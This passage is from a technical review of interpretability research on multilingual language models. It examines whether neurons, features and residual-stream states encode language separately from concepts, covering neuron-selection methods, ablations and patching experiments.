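Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead measured how well each unit predicts the language of a text. Using 500 texts in each of six languages, they averaged the unit's activation over each text and calculated its average precision, which is high if the unit is most active on texts in the target language. For each language, they kept the 1,000 units with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, which tend to have unusually low activations in that language.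 The units are not all MLP neurons, since Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million units in Llama 2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons.

In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, any two languages had 21 to 93 units in common out of the 2,000 selected for each, or less than 5%. Two random lists of 2,000 units would share about 18, so French and Chinese, the pair with the most overlap, shared five times as many as that. The low overlap is partly a product of the method. If a unit responds equally to French and Spanish, its responses don't separate French texts from Spanish ones, so its average precision for French is only about 0.5 and it will rank below units that respond to French alone.

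Kojima and colleagues also fixed each language's units at their median values for that language and generated text from the models without a prompt. In XGLM-564M, the share of texts in German rose from 0 to 95%. The effect was weaker in Llama 2 7B, where the target language's share rose from 14.5% to 35.7% on average.

In one example, they asked Llama 2 7B to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu into an unnamed target language, and it repeated the English. When they fixed the German units at their medians, the model produced a recognisable German translation. A fixed value can't carry information about a particular sentence, so the model evidently didn't need these units to represent its content. The French, Spanish and Japanese versions also kept the main content, although the Chinese version got the site's name wrong. This is only one sentence, and other units may have supplied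 the same information, but it suggests that units can control the output language without carrying the content.

### Requiring that ablation hurt the right language

A neuron can be active mainly in one language even though the model makes little use of it, as was true of most of the German detectors in Pythia-70M. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore defines a set of neurons as language-specific if switching them off lowers performance more in the target language than in the others.

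To find candidates, they start from the model's output score and work backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons according to their contributions. This gives each neuron a relevance score for each text. For each neuron and language, they calculate the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. They select neurons whose kurtosis in the target language is high compared with other neurons in the same layer.

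The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, in percent, after different groups of neurons were set to zero. The random group is the one matched in size to the Chinese set.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, from CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, from CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
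| Vietnamese, from CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Vietnamese, from LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons matter most for Vietnamese, but they also matter considerably for English and Chinese. Removing them lowered accuracy by 15 points in Vietnamese, 11 in English and 7 in Chinese, while removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons had almost no effect. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. Removing CRANE's neurons eliminated all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, about half of it in English and two thirds in Chinese.

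The Chinese set fails CRANE's criterion. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese, while the random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy more. Le and Li describe the pattern as consistent across languages, but in this test it holds clearly only for Vietnamese and narrowly for English.

Kurtosis may also select for content. A neuron that contributes about equally to every Vietnamese text has low kurtosis, while one that contributes heavily to a few Vietnamese texts and nothing to the rest has high kurtosis. A conjunctive neuron would produce the second pattern if those few texts shared a subject. Le and Li do not examine which texts give their neurons the extreme scores.

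### Neurons that belong to a few languages together

Chinese may have been difficult to isolate because few neurons are specific to Chinese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) supports this explanation, using a method that can assign a neuron to a group of languages.

The method uses the full range of a neuron's gate activations rather than just how often they are above zero. Suppose a neuron's value is always close to 5 in German and close to 1 in every other language. It separates German from the others perfectly, but its LAPE is as high as possible because it is positive on every token. The method instead measures how much a neuron's activation distributions for two languages overlap. If the activation is low on 10% of German tokens and 60% of English tokens, medium on 20% and 30%, and high on 70% and 10%, the overlap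 is the sum of the smaller share at each level, 10 + 20 + 10 = 40%.

For each neuron, the team splits the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. The team treats the smaller group as the neuron's language or languages, and keeps only the 1% of neurons with the clearest separation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, tested on seven languages, 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, and 57.6% were associated with only Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in this Chinese-Japanese group with their averages in the other languages raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Doing the same with the neurons associated with Chinese alone raised the Chinese loss by only 0.01. French and Spanish shared a smaller group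 of 129 neurons, and most of the neurons associated with either language were associated with no other.

Replacing the LAPE neurons for English did no measurable damage, while replacing the team's English neurons raised the English loss by 1.47. In the models the team studied, 63% to 72% of the single-language English neurons have a negative average activation on English text. A method that counts positive activations can't detect these neurons, which may be one reason Tang and colleagues found so few English neurons.

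Replacing a neuron's activation with an average changes it more if the activation differs widely between languages, so replacing the selected neurons' activations might have raised the loss more only because those activations changed more. To check this, the team shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss in the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

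Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so the neurons they have in common may respond to the script rather than to either language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the effect of script by using LAPE to select units for Hindi, Chinese and other languages, first in the original script and then in the Latin alphabet. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the romanised sets shared almost no units with the English ones. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less, often leaving a similarity above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The split by script persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well. A neuron that LAPE assigns to Hindi may therefore respond to the Devanagari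 script, or to particular tokens written in it, and not respond to the same Hindi sentence in Latin letters.

### The same test for languages and for subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tests whether content has dedicated neurons, as languages do, by applying the same measure to both. It records the average size of each neuron's activation in four kinds of text, then calculates each kind's share of the total. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each. One comparison used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other used English questions from four academic areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

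Across three models with 939,008 neurons in total, no neuron had a share above 60% for an academic area, while between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had a share above 60% for a language or for code. A simple classifier that read many activations together could still identify the academic area with more than 85% accuracy, so information about the academic area is present but spread across neurons.

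This does not rule out single neurons that encode narrower content. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on almost every token, but 5 on the name "Paris", which makes up one in a thousand tokens in the humanities questions. Its average activation is 0.105 for the humanities and 0.1 elsewhere, so the humanities share is only 26%. Such a search could easily miss neurons like the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B.

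Armstrong and colleagues also set the 2% of neurons most selective for each language to zero and gave the models maths problems in English. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points more than removing random ones, but the difference was close to zero in the other two models. The test is small, so chance could account for some of the difference. If the difference is real, some neurons that are most active on Chinese text also help with English maths.

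### Culture neurons

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* attempts to separate content from language directly. The study covers English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and associates each with a culture.

The researchers identified two sets of neurons for each language. They found the language set by applying LAPE to Wikipedia text, and the culture set by applying it to MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets that includes proverbs, idioms, literature, survey statements about values, and questions about local knowledge. They call the neurons that appear in the culture set but not the language set "pure" culture neurons. Averaged over the languages and four models, these made up 56.7% of the culture set, and the rest were also in the language set.

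The subtraction leaves neurons that met the cutoff on MUREL but not on Wikipedia. Besides cultural content, MUREL contains dialect, slang and polite forms, which are rare in an encyclopedia. A neuron that responds to informal German would therefore count as a pure culture neuron even if it did not respond to cultural content. So would a neuron that falls just inside the lowest 1% on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia. One could estimate how much of the 56.7% arises in these ways by comparing two collections of German text that differ in style but not in cultural content.

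In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the pure neurons to zero raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on MUREL text about 76.3% as much as removing the full culture set did. Perplexity rose mainly on text from the target culture.

That result does not confirm that the neurons are independent of language. The researchers' example survey statement for Germany, "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"), is in German. If the rest of the German material is too, disabling neurons for a style of German would hurt performance on the test text just as disabling neurons for German culture would. A clearer test would use English text about German customs and German text about customs elsewhere. Disabling neurons that encode only German culture should hurt performance on the English text but not on the German text.

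The study also reports that no neuron was in the pure set for all six cultures, as evidence that cultural representations are highly specific. But the search excludes any neuron that is equally active on text from all six, because such a neuron has the highest possible entropy.

### Neurons that move a sentence between regions

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* suggests that some language-selective neurons move representations between regions of the residual stream, which would give them a function even if they do not carry content. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, sentences in different languages occupy separate regions. These regions converge in the middle layers, though not completely for Japanese and Korean, and separate again near the output. On this hypothesis, Type-1 neurons move a sentence's representation into the common region, and Type-2 neurons move it back to its language's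 region.

To find them, the researchers average the residual stream over 1,000 sentences to get the centre C of the target region. For Type-1 neurons, they average over parallel sentences in English and the other language. If h is the state just before the MLP, a is the neuron's activation and v is its output vector, then its score is the average over sentences of

similarity(h + a·v, C) − similarity(h, C)

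A positive score means the neuron's output, on its own, brings sentences closer to the centre. The researchers looked for Type-1 neurons in layers 1 to 20 and Type-2 neurons in layers 21 to 32, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for each language.

The two types differ in how strongly their activation depends on the language. The researchers measured this with the correlation ratio, which is higher when a neuron's activation depends more on whether the sentence is in the target language. The ratio was between 0.03 and 0.05 for Type-1 neurons in Dutch, Korean and Italian, and 0.16 in Japanese. For Type-2 neurons, it was between 0.16 and 0.25. Languages also shared more Type-1 neurons than Type-2 neurons. Dutch and Italian shared about 860 of their 1,000 Type-1 neurons and about 675 of their Type-2 neurons. Japanese and Italian shared about 580 Type-1 neurons and 410 Type-2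 neurons.

Type-1 neurons matter for recalling facts. The researchers took questions that the model had answered at least partly correctly and set the 1,000 Type-1 neurons for the language to zero. The average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. It fell much less in Japanese, from 0.66 to 0.51, and in Korean, from 0.64 to 0.58. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

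The order of the languages does not fit the hypothesis well. Italian and Dutch start out close to English, so they should need the least help to reach a common region centred partly on English, yet they were harmed most. Perhaps the neurons do something else that Italian and Dutch depend on, or perhaps Japanese and Korean rely less on the common region because they never fully enter it.

If Type-2 neurons work as the hypothesis proposes, they can be essential for a German answer without containing any facts. Suppose the middle layers have produced a vector r for the city of Rome, and Type-2 neurons add the same vector g for German whatever the text is about. Let the output vector be r + g for the German word "Rom" and r + e for the English "Rome", where e stands for English. The words for Athens use a vector t in place of r. If r, t, g and e all have length 1 and are at right angles to each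 other, the scores after the Type-2 neurons have added g are as follows.

| Word | Output vector | Score with the state r + g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rom | r + g | 2 |
| Rome | r + e | 1 |
| Athen | t + g | 1 |
| Athens | t + e | 0 |

The German word for the right city scores highest, although no neuron responds to Rome and German together. Switching off the language neurons leaves the state at r, so "Rom" and "Rome" both score 1. An experimenter who accepted only German answers would see recall fail, even though the fact was still there. Real vocabularies are less regular than this, and a model may need conjunctive neurons for some words, but a drop in correct German answers does not show that it has them.

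### What a search by language averages away

All of these searches for language neurons average over what the text is about. If the concepts are the same in each language, averaging leaves only m + B(l) from the earlier formula and removes A and G, the terms that would reveal a response to content.

LAPE uses the share of positive activations rather than the average, but it has the same limitation. Here is how it would treat the four neurons from the earlier example of Paris and Rome in English and German.

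| Neuron | Active on English prompts | Active on German prompts | LAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept only | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Language only | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Conjunctive | 0% | 50% | 0 |

With two languages, the highest possible value is 0.69. LAPE therefore groups the additive neuron with the concept-only neuron, and the conjunctive neuron with the language-only one. In ordinary text, it would miss the conjunctive neuron because few German tokens relate to Paris. The neuron would be active far too rarely to meet the second requirement, which in the largest Llama 2 was activity on more than half of the tokens in some language. The neurons that pass could still respond more strongly to some German content than to other content, because LAPE doesn't measure the size of a positive activation.

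Comparing a neuron's full activation distributions across languages accounts for how strongly it activates, but not for which concept it responds to. A neuron that behaves differently on one German token in a thousand has German and English distributions that overlap by about 99.9%, so the method would discard it. Ablating a neuron on general text doesn't show whether it encodes content either, because a neuron that signals only the language can still affect content through later layers, as L3N669 does for German phrases.

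Selecting neurons by language therefore cannot establish whether they respond jointly to a concept and a language. To test this, one could record the selected neurons' activations on parallel prompts for many facts and estimate A and G. Finding the neurons that these searches miss requires varying both the concept and the language from the start.

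## Patching experiments that change the concept and the language separately

Patching experiments vary both the concept and the language. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy internal activations from one run into the other, usually the whole residual stream at one token position, and record how the answer changes. The experiments therefore test whether the model's state represents the concept separately from the language. Any single neuron contributes only part of that state.

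### Copying a state between two translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used single-word translation prompts. Each prompt gives five examples, the word to translate, and an opening quotation mark, after which the model writes its answer. In their main example, the source prompt translates BOOK from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates LEMON from French to Chinese. (Capitals stand for a concept in any language.) They copied the state at the final quotation mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

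The answer depends on what the copied state carries at that layer.

| Copied state carries | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Neither the concept nor the output language | LEMON in Chinese |
| The output language only | LEMON in Italian ("limone") |
| The concept only | BOOK in Chinese |
| Both | BOOK in Italian ("libro") |

If the model could only handle a concept and its output language as one unit, the answer would change directly from LEMON in Chinese to "libro". The two middle rows are possible only if one can change without the other.

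In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layers 0 to 11 did not change the answer, LEMON in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 the model mostly answered "limone" (Italian for lemon), and from about layer 16 it answered "libro" (Italian for book). The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does. These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts. Dumas and colleagues measured how likely the model was to name a concept in a given language by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its words in that language, such as "Katze" and "Kater" for CAT in German.

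BOOK in Chinese did not appear, because information about the language always reaches this position before information about the concept. To produce it, the researchers copied the state at the word being translated instead of at the quotation mark, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through every later one. The model then output BOOK in Chinese if the copying started at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, the last token already contained the concept LEMON from the original word.

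### Averaging a concept over several languages

These results don't rule out a subtler kind of entanglement, in which the state at the German word "Buch" represents the concept only as German expresses it and the model has a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues tested this with five source prompts that translated BOOK. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each paired with a different output language. They then copied the average of the five states into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

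Suppose the state for concept C in language l is a sum, z_C + z_l. The average over k languages is then

z_C + (z_l₁ + z_l₂ + … + z_lₖ) / k

so the concept part survives at full strength. If the states had no common concept part, the average would be a blend of five unrelated vectors, and a procedure that expects German should handle it badly.

Averaging over different language pairs raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, but averaging over five sets of examples for the same pair did not, so the gain came from varying the languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. They conclude that these models represent concepts independently of language.

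The test rules out states with nothing in common, but it doesn't rule out an interaction between concept and language. Each number in the state splits into m + A(c) + B(l) + G(c,l), just as a neuron's activation does. Averaging over languages keeps the concept term A(c) and shrinks the interaction G(c,l). A state with a sizeable interaction could therefore pass the test, and could even work better after averaging if the interaction was interfering. The researchers say that finding subtler entanglement needs finer probing. They used only simple, picturable nouns, not words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

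Some of the improvement also has little to do with better translation. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, using a larger set of 398 nouns, and had native speakers check the answers. French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado", and the unpatched model sometimes chose the fruit. Most languages use different words for the two, so the average across languages contained only the intended meaning. Patching also stopped the model from copying French "tour" into English when the right answer was "tower". Both effects require a representation that several languages share, but because of them, the size of the gain is a poor measure of that representation's quality.

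Körner and colleagues also compared the state averaged over languages with a state from an English-only copying task. When the model had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the averaged state worked at least as well as the English one. This suggests that the shared state is not simply the English one.

### Language and content in newer models

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied whole sentences instead of words. They found sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other, then copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they also copied in a state from the good run of a different sentence, and an average over all the good runs. All three states can carry the output language, but only the state from the same sentence can carry that sentence's content.

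The first test on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, used pairs whose good run produced English. All the copied states began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16, but the state from the same sentence had no measurable advantage until layer 17. In a reading test with four possible answers, copying the state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the state from a different question stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Qwen3.5-9B, the language changed at layer 18 and the content at layer 19. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding layers were 13 and 14, though the change was more gradual.

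Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default towards English. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the early switch could reflect that request. The argument for a default is that most other output languages took over only at layers 22 to 24. Between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, or Russian and Ukrainian, patching changed the language of at most 12% of the outputs. The model may still select the language in these cases, since the prompt still names the original language and later layers may read it again from other positions.

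### Three steps in recalling a fact

Unlike translation, where the prompt contains the concept to be expressed, factual recall requires the model to supply it. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied recall in XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion), using English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic. They kept only facts that the model got right, which left very few in some languages. EuroLLM answered 2,332 correctly in English but only 31 in Persian, so they dropped the languages with the fewest correct answers from parts of the analysis.

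They started from a three-step account that Geva, Bastings and others had proposed for English models in 2023:

1. The model builds up a representation of the subject, adding information about France at the position of the word "France".
2. Attention passes the relation and the subject to the last token.
3. The later layers extract the answer.

Fierro and colleagues tested the first step by adding noise to the subject and then restoring the original output of selected layers. In EuroLLM, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer's score, as it does in the English model GPT-2 XL. The pattern was very similar across languages. XGLM showed no such effect in its early layers, even in English.

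For the second step, they blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the later layers. It was less clear where the last token picked up the relation, because the other words in the prompt mattered throughout the model.

For the third step, they checked which layers wrote a vector whose top-ranked token was the answer. In English, attention extracted most of the answers. In most other languages, the MLP layers of XGLM and EuroLLM also extracted answers that attention had not. Late neurons may therefore matter more for recall in those languages than English results suggest.

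### When the relation, the language and the subject arrive

None of those tests shows where the output language enters, so Fierro and colleagues used patching. They copied the last-token state from one factual prompt into another, and the source prompt was always in English.

Both prompts can be in English. For example, copying the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is" at the middle layers changes the answer to "Berlin", so the state there encodes the relation "capital" while the model still takes the subject from the second prompt. Copying it at later layers changes the answer to "Paris", because by then the state encodes the answer itself.

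The second prompt can instead ask in Spanish for the official language of France, with the state again taken from an English prompt about France's capital. If the relation reaches the last token before the output language does, patching at some layers should produce the capital in Spanish, "París". If the output language arrives first, patching at some layers should produce the second prompt's own answer in English, "French". The table gives the percentage of cases with each outcome for five of the languages.

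| Language of the second prompt | EuroLLM: new relation, old language ("París") | EuroLLM: old relation, new language ("French") | mT5: new relation, old language | mT5: old relation, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 41.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Russian | 61.7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Korean | 71.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Arabic | 52.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Vietnamese | 3.9 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

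In EuroLLM, the relation clearly comes first in every language tested except Vietnamese, which is not in its training data. The order is the same in XGLM for most languages, but less clear.

A third comparison kept the relation but changed the subject and the language. The researchers copied the state from an English prompt about the capital of France into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. In layers just before extraction, the model often gave Germany's capital with its English spelling, "Berlin" instead of "Berlín". In EuroLLM, the same kind of outcome occurred in 64% of cases with Russian and 76% with Korean. The model gave the capital of France in the second prompt's language in at most 7% of cases.

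The last token's state at this stage therefore carries the relation and the output language, but not yet the answer. Fierro and colleagues describe it as a function vector, a state that specifies an operation for the model to apply to whatever subject is in the prompt. Here the operation is "give the capital, in English".

An operation built from an English prompt can extract the answer from a Russian representation of Germany, so the subject's representation must be largely independent of language. Extraction does depend on language, because information about the output language has already reached the last token when extraction begins. These results are good evidence for shared recall, but they come from facts that the model answered correctly, and might differ for facts it can recall in only one language. The success rate also fell to 16% with Vietnamese in EuroLLM.

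The order differs from that in the translation experiments, where language came first, but in both tasks the model prepares the operation and then applies it to the content. In a translation prompt, the output language is part of the operation, and the word to be translated plays the role of the subject.

mT5 behaves differently. Its encoder reads the whole prompt, and a separate decoder writes the answer. The relation and the output language reached the decoder's last token at about the same depth, around layers 15 to 19, and the table shows few cases in which one had changed without the other. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains this. Every layer of mT5's decoder can consult the same finished encoder output, so it has no reason to collect the relation and the language at different times. In XGLM and EuroLLM, which have only a decoder, the representations of earlier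 words change from layer to layer, and the last token can collect each piece of information when it becomes available. The researchers leave open whether mT5 keeps the relation and the language separate.

### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed units smaller than whole states. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, they trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers with 30 million learned features. Each feature is active on only a small part of the text and ideally represents one recognisable thing. They then traced which features influenced the answer and tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

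The three circuits were very similar. Some features represent the operand, smallness, and others represent the operation of finding an antonym. Together they activate features for largeness. In parallel, features that detect the language of the opening quotation mark and the surrounding text help determine the output word. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified graph for every language.

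Using prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in three languages, the researchers separately changed the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the size features with heat features from the English word "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the features that detect the language, it gave the same answer in the new language. The synonym swap is less natural than it sounds, because the synonym features needed six times their normal activation. However, the answer changed at about the same strength, four times normal, in all three languages.

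Near the output, the circuit includes features specific to both a concept and a language, such as those that promote the Chinese word for "big". The circuit relies on such features less in English, because the multilingual features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages.

A learned feature for "big" in Chinese may not correspond to a single neuron, because each feature stands in for the work of many neurons. Training also rewards describing the model's activity with few features at a time, so it may produce one feature for a frequent combination of concept and language even where the model adds the two from separate sources. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it doesn't explain how attention connects the antonym features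 to the features for largeness.

They did include a control that the counts of shared neurons lack, comparing how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features were mostly specific to one language in the first and last layers and more often shared in the middle. They were also shared more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

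Small sets of features do not control the output language at every depth. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing the language through a few features in the final layers, but Qian and Scherrer could not do this in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B. Replacing the last token's state with one from an English-output run, or adding the average difference between the good and bad runs, switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English. Removing or adding three to seven hand-checked language features per layer produced English in at most 5% of outputs, no better than making no change. At layer 15, the 50 best features accounted for only about half of the direction that caused the switch. Another set of learned features might do better, but a direction in the residual stream can control the language without corresponding to a few identifiable units.

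### Shifting Chinese towards English

If language adds a constant vector to the state, subtracting that vector and adding the English one should make a Chinese prompt look English to the layers that follow. Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, tried this on mBERT and on a version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters. For each language and layer, they averaged the model's states over about 10,000 sentences to get a language vector v. At an early layer they changed the state h of a Chinese prompt to

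h − v_Chinese + v_English

and at a later layer they reversed the shift so that the model could answer in Chinese.

On mLAMA facts, average accuracy outside English rose from 20.0% to 20.6% in mBERT and from 18.0% to 21.7% in BLOOM. The gain in mBERT could be due to selection, because the researchers reported the best of the layer pairs they tried for each language, and a 12-layer model has 66 possible pairs. BLOOM's gain is larger, but BLOOM had only ten candidate answers per question, so guessing would score about 10%.

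They also used attribution to find the 20 main knowledge neurons for each relation, in each layer of mBERT, and compared the English and Chinese lists.

| Relations compared | Overlap before the shift | Overlap after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same relation | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Different relations | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The overlap rose slightly for the same relation, but it also rose for different relations, so the gap between the two grew only from 6.4 to 6.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the shift makes Chinese prompts activate neurons more like those that English prompts activate. The effect is too small to explain much of any improvement in recall.

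The unshifted figures are more informative. Two random lists of 20 neurons from a layer of 3,072 would overlap by less than 1%. But the lists for different relations overlap by 11.5%, so nearly two thirds of the overlap for the same relation may come from neurons that matter for many relations.

The shift should have raised the overlap much more if the language vector were the only difference between the two prompts, so Chinese and English prompts evidently differ in ways that a single average doesn't capture. But the overlap would probably stay below 100% even if the shift worked perfectly, because the attribution scores measure the effect on a Chinese answer in one case and an English answer in the other.

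### Separable states from mixed neurons

A state can represent the concept and the language separately even if every neuron that produces it mixes them. Let p and r be vectors for Paris and Rome, and e and g vectors for English and German. Two invented models each have four neurons that are either on or off. The table lists the active neurons for each prompt and the sum of their outputs.

| Prompt | Active neurons in model A | Active neurons in model B | Sum, in both models |
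| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris, English | Paris; English | Paris-in-English | p + e |
| Paris, German | Paris; German | Paris-in-German | p + g |
| Rome, English | Rome; English | Rome-in-English | r + e |
| Rome, German | Rome; German | Rome-in-German | r + g |

Model A has concept-only and language-only neurons, which each write one vector, while every neuron in model B is conjunctive and writes two. The vectors add up to the same sums in both models, so an experiment that copies or averages the sums will give the same result in both. Averaging the sums for Paris over the two languages leaves p at full strength, and replacing e with g changes the language without affecting the concept. But no neuron in model B contributes to Paris in both languages.

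The same problem arises for the neurons that read the state, because a neuron in the next layer can still require both p and g.

The patching results therefore fit a model with shared neurons, but they also fit one in which different neurons for each language write to a common representation. They are mainly evidence against a model that represents a fact in an unrelated form for each language through all its layers.

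Patching smaller parts can narrow this down. *Translation Heads* (2026) uses patching to identify individual attention heads, with one altered prompt for the language and another for the translation itself. A similar experiment on MLP neurons would distinguish the two invented models. It would copy the activations of selected neurons from an English prompt about Paris into a run on a German prompt about Rome. In model A, copying the Paris and Rome neurons changes the state from r + g to p + g, which is Paris in German. In model B, no choice of neurons can produce that state, because the neuron for Paris in German was not active in the English run.

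## Comparisons of successful and failed recall of one fact in different languages

Most patching studies of factual recall use only facts that the model gets right. But a model can often answer a question correctly in English and answer its translation incorrectly. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 7B answers "Toronto", even though "Ottawa" is the leading candidate in its middle layers.

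There are two main explanations for why a model can recall a fact in English but not in Chinese. On the missing-fact account, the model has learned the fact only in units that serve English. On the unreachable-fact account, the fact is in units that serve both languages, but either the Chinese prompt doesn't activate them, or it does and later layers produce the wrong word. The two accounts predict different things about a failed run.

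| Cause of the failure | Correct answer in the middle layers | Effect of adding a general signal that contains no facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing from this language's units | Absent | None, unless the signal makes the model use its English units |
| In shared units but not reached | Absent | Can restore the answer |
| Reached but not expressed | Present, perhaps as an English word | Can restore the answer |

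The answer is absent in both of the first two rows, so telling them apart requires an intervention. Even a successful intervention is hard to interpret because of the exception in the first row.

### Reading the answer at each layer

The Canadian example comes from Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using KLAR, their dataset of 2,619 facts. Each prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:" in the same language. They checked the whole answer rather than its first token because different answers can start with the same token, as the Chinese words for "South America" and "Antarctica" do in BLOOM.

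The logit lens tracks the answer through the model by scoring the vocabulary from an intermediate state as if it were the final one. In Llama 2's successful runs, it showed the correct answer starting to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in the prompt's language and in English. From layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the prompt's language kept rising.

Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the last token's state was for the same fact in two languages, and for two different facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain. The counts of shared neurons lacked this comparison. Between layers 12 and 28, the states for the same fact stayed similar while those for different facts became less similar. In these layers, the state evidently identifies the answer in a form that the languages share.

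They then looked at facts that a model got right in English and wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the last layer. They concluded that the model recalls the fact and then fails to convert it into the target language.

The individual examples support this, but the averages are weaker evidence. The correct answer could rise from rank 10,000 to rank 50 only because the model ranks city names higher in general. The averages also don't show how many failed runs had the correct answer in first place.

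### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers introduce the errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear map,

f(h) = Wh + b

where h is the state at layer 30 in Llama 2 or layer 21 in BLOOM. They estimated W and b for each language from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Language | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with shortcut | BLOOM | BLOOM with shortcut |
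| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 81.4 | 85.1 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 81.2 | 43.6 | 54.8 |
| Vietnamese | 73.3 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| Chinese | 53.9 | 61.4 | 35.5 | 43.9 |
| Average of all tested languages | 71.5 | 76.1 | 43.2 | 51.7 |

The shortcut helped in every language, including English, where the model has nothing to convert. In BLOOM, English gained the most. The shortcut therefore seems to correct some more general error in the last layers. In Llama 2, it narrowed the gap between English and Chinese only from 27.5 to 23.7 percentage points. It also starts two layers after the point where the English word begins to fall, so it can't bypass the whole conversion. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the map's layer and scale to maximize accuracy and report results on the full dataset.

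### Two kinds of failure in Llama 3.2

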